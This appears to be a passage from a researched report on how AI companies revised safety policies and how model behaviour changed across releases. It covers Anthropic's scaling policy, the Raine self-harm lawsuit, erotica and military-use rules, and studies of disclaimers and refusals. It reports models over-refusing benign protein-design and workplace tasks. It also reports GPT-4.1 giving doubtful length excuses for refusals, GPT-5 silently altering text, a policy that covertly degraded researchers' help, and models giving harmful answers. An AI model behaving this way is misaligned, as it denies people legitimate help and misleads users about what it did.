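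Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment. But he says the policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar promises, and that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He had helped METR develop the original idea. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR already expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI".

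METR had also proposed an escape clause for companies whose competitors rushed ahead. A company that used it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. In Karnofsky's view, this language was based on an overestimate of how clearly tests would reveal danger. Under the new policy, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, its risk report must instead compare its safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

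The disagreement is partly about what counts as a commitment. One commenter argued that a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because they could rewrite the policy if they did not. A defender replied that the policy had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, even though the company might later change it, and that the approach had depended on governments turning such policies into law.

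Both sides have a point, but the defence concedes a great deal when Karnofsky writes that he does not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. If he is right, the promise offered less protection than many people thought, and removing it mostly revealed an existing weakness. If he is wrong, Anthropic gave up a safeguard that might have held. Either way, outsiders who relied on the old text were less protected than they thought.

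Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises from AI companies were worthless. One commenter pointed to the money that Amodei and Karnofsky stood to gain from Anthropic's planned stock market listing. That financial interest is a good reason to want people without one to check Karnofsky's arguments, though it doesn't refute them.

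### When the change happened

Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether a company loosened its rules after learning something about safety or after a competitive event. In this case, the dates are mixed evidence.

Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he began in roughly February 2025, before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that May. Nine months after activating them, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk they guarded against was high. What it learned may have strengthened his case or persuaded colleagues, but it cannot have been what first convinced him. He also says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

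Jared Kaplan's explanation points to years of competition rather than to a particular release by a rival. The test works best when a company changes a rule within days or weeks of an outside event, and nobody at Anthropic named such an event as the cause.

The date when Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models may be more revealing. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said that the company first had these models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026. Anthropic dropped the promise that same month. Nothing public shows that the models would have triggered a pause under the old policy. But the company was clearly approaching the point at which the policy could become a serious constraint, and it wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

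A company that relaxes a safety rule just before the rule would constrain it may be escaping an inconvenient promise or fixing a genuine flaw. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last possible moment to change the rules would have sent a worse signal to other developers. Barkett and colleagues' test has no category for changes made just before a rule takes hold.

Something similar had happened on a smaller scale the year before, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company first activated ASL-3. That month a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of retreating as its first ASL-3 model approached release. Anthropic published a redline of version 2.2, so outsiders could inspect the edits. But outsiders have little time to object when a company revises its safeguards shortly before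 it needs them.

Anthropic still delayed releases and training for safety reasons after dropping the promise. It kept its Mythos-class models from general release until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Amodei said the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. In November he announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended), as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No incident had forced the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

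Anthropic therefore showed considerable restraint after giving up its promise to pause. Its policy text did not predict its behaviour, at least in the short term. But a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the people in charge want it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

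That assurance leaves the decision with Anthropic's leaders, which is what the critics had complained about. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an agreement during the pause.

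Dropping the promise was a deliberate decision, so it was not normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. Identifiable people argued for it, weighed the objections and obtained the board's approval, knowing that many would see it as a retreat. It was partly a trade-off and partly what its designer sincerely regarded as a recalibration. The full revision went further than the evidence offered for it, strengthening only four existing commitments while weakening, removing or relocating 56. The 2024 narrowing of the promise attracted much less attention and looks more like gradual erosion, though no comparable account exists of what the people involved believed at the time.

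### Disputes over applying a rule

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a rule still in its safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI treated this coding model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to the company's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

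OpenAI may have always understood the rule that way and worded it poorly, or it may have settled on that interpretation when the model was ready, changing the standard in practice without editing the text. Only records from before the release could show which happened.

xAI's rule about honesty was much clearer. Its framework of December 2025 said that the company would deploy a system only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it believes when under pressure to lie. This was an undemanding standard, since a model could be dishonest in 49% of cases and still pass, but anyone with the test could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced the figure with a general promise to apply acceptance criteria to each risk it identified, "incorporating a margin of security". The new approach might be better, because a single benchmark is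 a crude measure of honesty. Zhu found no explanation from xAI of why it had dropped the number.

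## Rules on what chatbots may say and be used for, compared over time

Many more people tell a chatbot that they want to die, or ask it for a sex scene, than will ever ask for the kind of help that safety frameworks aim to prevent. Armed forces now buy the same models. AI companies have rewritten their rules on all three uses. Dated versions of the rules show what a company changed and when, but not why, or whether the product changed too.

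### Three texts on self-harm

OpenAI's *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, dated July 2022, contains instructions the company used to fine-tune ChatGPT, or train it further on chosen examples. The assistant was to respond to several kinds of "inappropriate content", including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, with a refusal such as "I can't answer that".

OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 8 May 2024 treated a request for harmful help separately from a conversation with someone in distress. The revision of 12 February 2025 kept that division and expanded both parts.

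| Text | Harmful requests | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | No separate instruction in the list |
| May 2024 | Must not encourage or enable self-harm | Let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources when applicable; do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Must not encourage or enable self-harm; always advise immediate help if danger is imminent | Be supportive; when appropriate, gently encourage them to seek support and/or provide crisis resources; "never change or quit the conversation" |

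### The allegation in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August and amended their claim on 22 October. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI twice weakened its self-harm rules to keep users engaged. Ostrovsky (2025) reports in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that the amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Their lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

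The instruction not to quit the conversation is the most troubling part of the new rules. On the day the family first sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long ones. An instruction to keep talking can therefore keep a suicidal person in a long conversation, where the safeguards are weakest. Edelson PC also cites OpenAI's own later tests, in which GPT-4o correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts but only 73.5% in longer conversations.

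The complaint is less convincing about what the earlier rules required. It describes the 2022 guidelines as a ban on "any discussion" of suicide, but the list covers requests for certain kinds of content. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts isn't obviously asking for content that promotes or depicts self-harm, although "depicts" is a broad word. The July 2022 text may also have changed before May 2024, although the complaint assumes it didn't, since Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had updated the guidelines that December.

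In the May 2024 text, OpenAI made the ban on encouraging self-harm a hard rule, while users and developers could override the instruction to stay in the conversation. The complaint, however, also calls engagement the text's "primary directive" and ranks the ban second.

The lawyers allege that OpenAI removed self-harm from its "disallowed content" in February 2025. The May 2024 text had no list with that name, so OpenAI was introducing a list that left self-harm out, as Ostrovsky describes it. The self-harm ban was still a hard rule, under its own heading elsewhere in the new document. The lawyers say it was replaced by an instruction to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm", but that was a separate rule, which OpenAI illustrated with a gas leak and a first-time chainsaw user. The complaint acknowledges that the ban survived and argues that OpenAI knew it was ineffective. *News Alert*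 (2025), the plaintiffs' summary of their case, wrongly describes the ban as "downgraded" to taking care.

The February revision loosened some rules. In 2024 the assistant was supposed to provide crisis resources whenever they were applicable, but in 2025 it could encourage the user to seek support instead, except in cases of imminent danger. OpenAI also changed "should not" quit to "should never" quit, and it told the assistant never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Without asking, it is harder to tell whether an ambiguous question comes from a novelist or from someone in danger. These changes are smaller than the ones the lawyers describe, but a reader looking only for a missing ban would overlook them.

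### The case for staying in the conversation

Suicide-prevention guidance gives OpenAI some support. The US National Institute of Mental Health advises people who are worried about someone to ask directly about suicide, listen, help keep the person safe, connect them with a crisis line or someone they trust, and stay in touch afterwards. Replying only "I can't answer that" does none of this, and may leave a person who has just disclosed something painful feeling rejected. Replacing it with a supportive answer could be a sensible change.

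But that guidance is for human helpers, who are supposed to bring other people in. A chatbot that listens for hours without doing so follows only half of it. A better rule than the 2024 wording would probably have told the chatbot to respond warmly, refuse harmful help and keep directing the person towards human support, and limited how long it could continue alone. Neither version contained such a limit.

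OpenAI's reasons are only partly public. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that the company had trained ChatGPT not to cut off conversations about suicide because users find that jarring. This could reflect concern for users, a wish to keep them using the product, or both. OpenAI's short explanation of the February revision, added to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), emphasises customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom. It doesn't mention self-harm or any evidence that the earlier rule on it was too strict.

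Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen’s Death* that Futurism asked OpenAI why it had made the changes and whether it had consulted mental health experts. A spokesperson replied with condolences and a list of current safeguards. In August 2025, OpenAI had written that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that it was working with more than 90 physicians, but this doesn't establish whom it consulted in 2024.

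The evidence of a commercial motive is circumstantial. Edelson PC point out that OpenAI published the first Model Spec five days before launching GPT-4o, while competing intensely with Google, and that OpenAI's valuation later rose from $86 billion to $300 billion. They also allege that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that a party believes a claim without direct knowledge of it.

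### What OpenAI answered, and where the case stands

In November 2025 OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it added that he had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The family's lawyers say that ChatGPT used the word "suicide" more than 1,200 times and referred him to a crisis line in only 20% of those exchanges, according to Harrison Dupré. Both counts can be right, since 20% of 1,200 is 240, which is more than 100, but a jury could not learn from either count what the chatbot did in the conversations that mattered most.

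TechSpot reported that OpenAI also argued Raine had misused ChatGPT, because its terms prohibit asking the chatbot for advice about self-harm. This argument fits awkwardly with the Model Spec, in which OpenAI had written detailed instructions for conversations with suicidal users, including one who says "I think I might actually kill myself". OpenAI plainly expected such conversations. A company can forbid a use in its terms and still prepare for it, but the terms do little to protect a teenager in crisis.

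The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) groups the case with other suits over ChatGPT. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. Four private suits filed the same day will probably join the coordinated cases, which were still pending on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. The claim that OpenAI changed its rules to increase engagement remains an allegation, but the litigation may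 bring out internal records that could test it.

### Whether ChatGPT followed the new text

When OpenAI published the Model Spec in May 2024, it wrote in the document that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although it had based parts of it on earlier training guidelines. The complaint nevertheless describes the Model Spec as if publishing it had changed ChatGPT's behaviour. According to OpenAI's August 2025 post, the company had been training its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. If so, ChatGPT's behaviour had changed more than a year before the published rule did. OpenAI made that statement while facing a lawsuit, which is a reason for caution, but it had mentioned the earlier guidelines before Raine began using ChatGPT regularly.

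The effect of the February 2025 revision is also uncertain. *News Alert* reports that Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. His lawyers attribute both increases to the revision, but they also say ChatGPT had begun giving him dangerous information in January, before OpenAI published it. His use might have grown because his condition was worsening, because the chatbot encouraged him, or both, and one person's history is not enough to separate these causes.

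Medical disclaimers are a clearer example of a product changing while its rule stayed in place. The May 2024 Model Spec called for medical answers to include a concise statement of the assistant's limits. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, disclaimers disappeared from GPT-4o's answers about mammograms over the next six months. The February 2025 revision still called for a disclaimer, but let the assistant recommend professional help instead of stating that it was not a professional. This brought the rule closer to what the model was already doing. The change is consistent with OpenAI relaxing the rule to match the model's behavior, but OpenAI could also have decided independently that a referral was more useful than a disclaimer.

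Researchers can check for such gaps by testing models against their makers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) does this for 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts. In its main analysis, a model from the same company as the tested model judges whether each answer follows that company's specification. This tests whether a developer's models are consistent with one another, but if the judge and the tested model misinterpret a rule in the same way, the judge may miss the violation.

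In October 2025, OpenAI tightened its standard safety tests for future models by adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

### Erotica for adults

OpenAI prohibited the use of its models for erotica after learning in spring 2021 that players of a text adventure game built on them were using it for sexual fantasies, including some about children. Steven Adler, who led product safety at the company and whose team discovered the problem, described it in The New York Times in October 2025. He wrote that the players often started these stories, but that the model sometimes steered them that way.

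The later texts relax this position in stages. In 2022 the assistant had to refuse anything "meant to arouse sexual excitement", apart from sex education and wellness. The May 2024 Model Spec barred content unsuitable for a professional setting, including erotica. In February 2025, OpenAI permitted erotica in creative and other contexts where it was "appropriate". In its example, the assistant could refuse a request for a steamy story set on a train or write a scene without explicit detail. OpenAI still prohibited sexual content involving minors in every circumstance, and said it had limited this absolute prohibition to that content "to maximize freedom for our users".

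In the same document, OpenAI said that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to offer one. Sam Altman was therefore carrying out a plan the company had already published when he announced on 14 October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and could now relax the rules because it had mitigated the serious problems.

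Altman argued that the company should "treat adult users like adults". The case for allowing explicit fiction is strong. Adults may lawfully read and write erotica, and a company whose chatbot refuses to help with it imposes its own taste on them. A ban also hinders novelists, and may send people to services with weaker protections against deepfakes or content involving children.

The argument is weaker for a sexual relationship with the chatbot itself, because a chatbot, unlike a novel, can remember a user's secrets and adapt its replies to keep the user happy. The Raine family's lawyers objected in *News Alert* that erotic chatbots would deepen the emotional bonds that made ChatGPT dangerous. Adler asked OpenAI to publish evidence that the mental health problems had eased. Age checks are also difficult. Any system that estimates age will admit some minors and turn away some adults, and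 reducing one error usually increases the other.

OpenAI missed its December date for adult mode and postponed the launch into 2026. In March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. A researcher who counted announcements would have recorded a major loosening of the rules the previous October, although the feature had still not launched five months later. The delay is also evidence against the idea that each relaxation makes the next one inevitable. Adult mode was a single, conspicuous step, so staff, advisers and the press had a chance to object before it happened.

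### Military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version still banned using the company's services to develop or use weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI's changelog described the update as clearer and more specific to each service, and did not mention this removal. The public learned of it on 12 January, when Sam Biddle reported it in The Intercept.

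OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to develop tools for securing widely used software. The old ban was arguably too broad, since it could have stopped an army doctor from summarising medical notes. But the new wording permits far more than those examples. A model that helps analysts select a target is not, in a narrow sense, developing or using a weapon, and the policy did not make clear to outsiders which uses of this kind OpenAI allowed.

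Google's change was more explicit. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, the company pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both pledges on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in a post that day that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

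The best argument for this change is that democratic governments need capable defences, and if a company refuses the work, it may simply go to a less careful supplier. The argument against it is that employees and outsiders could hold Google to the old pledge, whereas almost any contract can be described as having appropriate oversight. Google stated its geopolitical reasons openly, so the change looks much more like a deliberate trade-off than a standard that slipped unnoticed.

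In 2026 the Pentagon, itself a customer, pressed AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic already sold to the military but refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

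OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said the deal contained similar limits, and after criticism it added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later. Critics doubted that the limits would be binding, because the contract also allowed all lawful uses and the government has considerable influence over what is lawful. The episode shows that a company can keep to a rule even when doing so harms it considerably. It also shows that comparing public policies over time could miss the limits that matter most, which may now be in contracts that outsiders can read only in extracts.

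### Anthropic's withdrawn restriction

Some restrictions are not worth keeping. In June 2026 Anthropic told Wired that it was withdrawing a policy that had quietly hampered researchers who were using its new model, Claude Fable 5, to create competing AI models (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*).

A developer could defend such a restriction by arguing that helping others build powerful models spreads dangerous capabilities. The restriction also protects the developer's market position, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart. The secrecy was a problem under either motive, because a researcher who is openly refused can switch to another model, but one who unknowingly gets worse help may blame the experiment and publish a false result.

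Dropping this restriction let people do more with Claude, but it also made the product more trustworthy for the outside researchers who test whether AI systems are safe. Counting every withdrawn restriction as erosion would therefore misclassify this one.

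## Model behaviour measured across releases

Researchers can check whether a chatbot's behaviour has changed along with its rules by giving successive versions the same prompts and comparing the answers. Using the same prompts keeps the baseline fixed, even between versions released years apart. Studies of medical warnings, refusals and harmful answers have found both loosening and tightening.

### Disclaimers on medical answers

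The mammogram results from Sharma and colleagues are part of a larger test. Between February and April 2025, the team tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 images, submitting each one three times. The images were mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. The questions came from popular internet searches, with 100 in each of five areas, including emergencies, drug interactions and mental health.

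As with the mammograms, a disclaimer had to state the model's own limits, as in "I am an AI", so advice to see a doctor did not count. The share of answers to the questions that had a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, so the rate for medication questions could hardly fall further. Rates also differed between companies in 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

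The paper reports that the share of answers about images that included disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not match its results for individual models. GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were at or near zero, while Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four models is about 10%. There is good evidence of a steep decline at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, but Gemini still often included disclaimers.

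### Advice to see a doctor

Leaving out referrals makes a large difference to the results. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) covers 908 answers, collected from four models in July 2025, to 227 real questions that patients had sent to online doctors. In 97% of the answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and it did so more strongly in more urgent cases. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the test by Sharma and colleagues, but 89% of its answers in Reis's study contained an explicit or urgent referral.

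The two sets of questions differed. Reis kept only questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone in person, and a referral is a natural answer to such questions. The study also placed disclaimers and referrals on one five-point scale and recorded only the highest point each answer reached, so the score of an answer with a referral might not show that it lacked a disclaimer. The study tested the models on a single day, so it cannot show whether referrals were becoming more or less common.

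A much larger test from November 2026 includes several generations of models. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) described 19 mental health cases to 41 models in the voice of a clinician, a relative or the patient, and asked what the model would recommend. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% advised consulting a professional and 11% had a disclaimer. Another AI model did the counting and somewhat overcounted referrals, finding them in 85% of a sample of answers where human reviewers found them in 74%.

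The table compares an earlier and a later model from six developers, using only the answers to patients.

| Developer | Models compared | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers with a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31%, then 1% | 98%, then 93% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Plus, Qwen 3.8 Max | 91%, then 4% | 99%, then 100% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.6 | 56%, then 40% | 98%, then 100% |
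| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5%, then 0% | 96%, then 100% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Fable 5 | 2%, then 2% | 95%, then 99% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2%, then 1% | 96%, then 76% |

Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across generations, and these pairs make the decline look more consistent than it was. Alibaba's disclaimer rate, for instance, rose before it fell because some of its older, smaller models rarely gave disclaimers. Still, most of the newest models rarely give disclaimers, and nearly all of them still refer patients to a professional. The exception is Mistral, whose drop in referrals matters more than the loss of a disclaimer about being an AI.

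Rates from different studies do not form a single trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental health answers in the earlier test but only 12% of its answers to patients in this one. Differences between the tests' questions may explain most of the gap, or OpenAI may have changed the model it offered under that name.

### How far accuracy excuses a missing warning

Sharma and colleagues found a link between higher accuracy and fewer disclaimers. The link was clear for mammograms but not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin conditions taken separately.

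Better accuracy is a fair reason to warn less often, because warning on every correct answer may teach people to skip warnings or put them off good advice. But a model that is right nine times in ten still misleads one patient in ten, and patients can't tell whether their own answer is wrong. The harm also depends on how many people act on a wrong answer without checking it. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the share of users who don't check rises from 30% to 60% because the answers sound more confident. The share of users who act on a wrong answer stays at 6%.

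A company that was recalibrating its warnings would probably keep them where mistakes would do the most harm. The older models did this to some extent. GPT-4 Turbo included a disclaimer in about a third of its answers about mammograms, but in 52% when the image was highly suggestive of cancer. By November 2024, GPT-4o included no disclaimers even for those images.

A newer model is not always safer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real health conversations from four countries. Among 240 people who had taken health questions to both GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.1, the researchers flagged safety problems in 19.0% of the GPT-5 conversations and 27.8% of the GPT-5.1 conversations. These people may have asked harder questions later on, but GPT-5.1 still did worse when the researchers adjusted for topic and country.

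### Why fewer refusals need not mean less safety

Refusals are harder to interpret than disclaimers because a refusal can be right or wrong. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones. The company is considering two new versions, each of which would halve the refusal rate.

| | Current version | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 90 refused, 10 answered | 90 refused, 10 answered | 30 refused, 70 answered |
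| 900 harmless requests | 180 refused, 720 answered | 45 refused, 855 answered | 105 refused, 795 answered |
| Overall refusal rate | 27% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

Candidate A is clearly better than the current version because it refuses as many harmful requests and far fewer harmless ones. Candidate B answers seven times as many harmful requests as the current version. The overall refusal rate alone would not distinguish the two candidates.

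Real chatbots can also answer a harmful request harmlessly, for example by explaining the law instead of helping someone break it. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, measured this with 726 prompts that 26 professional testers wrote to draw out illegal, unethical or false material. They gave the prompts to four models and later to their successors, and people rated every answer from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". Raters marked generic refusals, such as "I can't help with that", separately. The percentages below are shares of all ratings, calculated from the paper's counts.

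| Model | Generic refusal | Harmful to any degree | Moderately harmful or worse | Extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 19.2% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 26.6% | 12.7% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 19.1% | 8.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 8.7% |
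| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 62.4% | 53.4% | 22.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 54.9% | 43.4% | 13.6% |

GPT-5 gave almost no generic refusals, yet raters found nearly three-quarters of its answers harmless. Ford and colleagues describe the GPT and Claude results as "alignment drift", because answers rated harmful to any degree became more common. For GPT, however, the whole increase was in the "mildly harmful" category, and the most severe ratings fell by more than two-thirds. The evidence of drift is stronger for the newer Claude model, because ratings of moderate harm or worse also rose, from 5.7% to 8.2%.

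Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones. Raters mostly disagreed over neighbouring categories, so a slightly stricter second group could have produced many of the extra "mildly harmful" ratings. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, though, since the newer Qwen and Pixtral models did better than their predecessors. The paper also reports inconsistent success rates for attacks on the older models. For text prompts to GPT-4o, the main text gives about 4% and an appendix gives 30%.

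Refusals have gone up and down even within one line of models. *RAW* (2026) examined real conversations with the March 2023, November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-4, and found that refusals of the riskiest requests rose and then partly fell back. It also estimated that a refusal reduced users' likelihood of re-engaging by 17.4 percentage points for the March version and 9.8 points for the January version. A company that tracks engagement therefore has a reason to dislike refusals, even correct ones.

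### Changes that no one announced

Most of these studies compare one named model with another. A company can also change a model without renaming it, and detecting such changes requires repeated tests. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that runs these tests every two weeks. It sends models 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, asks them to repeat the text, and records refusals.

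In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. This fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less, but GPT-4.1 gave the length of the page as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Without the refusals based on length, the rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%. The length explanation is doubtful, because GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of pages longer than one it had refused as too long. GPT-5 also sometimes altered or left out text without openly refusing, and the refusal rate does not include those answers.

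The system also detected sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, and GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion rose to 30% soon afterwards. Texas was passing a law against distributing abortion pills that week, but there is no evidence of a connection. Both changes made the chatbots more restrictive about encyclopaedia articles.

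Each topic had at most about ten pages, so a few changed answers can shift the refusal rate considerably. To check for chance, Dai and colleagues tested several pages on GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests. The reruns confirm that refusals were common by then, but without similar reruns from before the change, they cannot confirm that refusals had been rare a month earlier.

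### Measuring over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, researchers give a model requests that are harmless but look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count how many it refuses. XSTest, the first test set for this purpose, has 250 such prompts, and a later one, OR-Bench, has 80,000.

Refusals can be hard to identify. Many safety tests use a classifier, a program that labels each answer safe or unsafe. As *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a classifier will correctly label a refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Researchers can instead search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but they will miss refusals that are worded differently. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, counted an answer as a refusal only when two AI judges from other companies agreed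 that it was one.

Jordan also found that six models from 2025 and 2026 did so well on the older sets of harmless prompts that a good score on those sets is no longer very informative. This is progress, but over-refusal persists in specialised work. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested AI agents in 106 workplace scenarios where they had to decide whether to go ahead with an action. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have stopped. A single accuracy figure would hide this imbalance. A program that approved every action would be right in 52.8% of the scenarios.

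### A model that became stricter

The clearest example of tightening between releases comes from biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts about designing proteins, in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set much the same task but for different targets. In one group, the task is to design a protein that sticks to an ordinary human protein (the benign version), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin ("dual-use", meaning that the work could be used for either medicine or a weapon).

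The team put every prompt to three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus five times in May 2026.

| Prompts | Opus 4.5 refused | Opus 4.6 refused | Opus 4.7 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were practically identical. By the majority of the five attempts, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Of the 23, 21 were benign and two were borderline.

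Weidener and colleagues measured how well a model distinguishes dual-use prompts from benign ones by subtracting its refusal rate for benign prompts from its rate for dual-use prompts. A perfect score would be 1. The score fell from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.23 for Opus 4.7. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, even though its overall refusal rate was about half that of Opus 4.7. It refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones.

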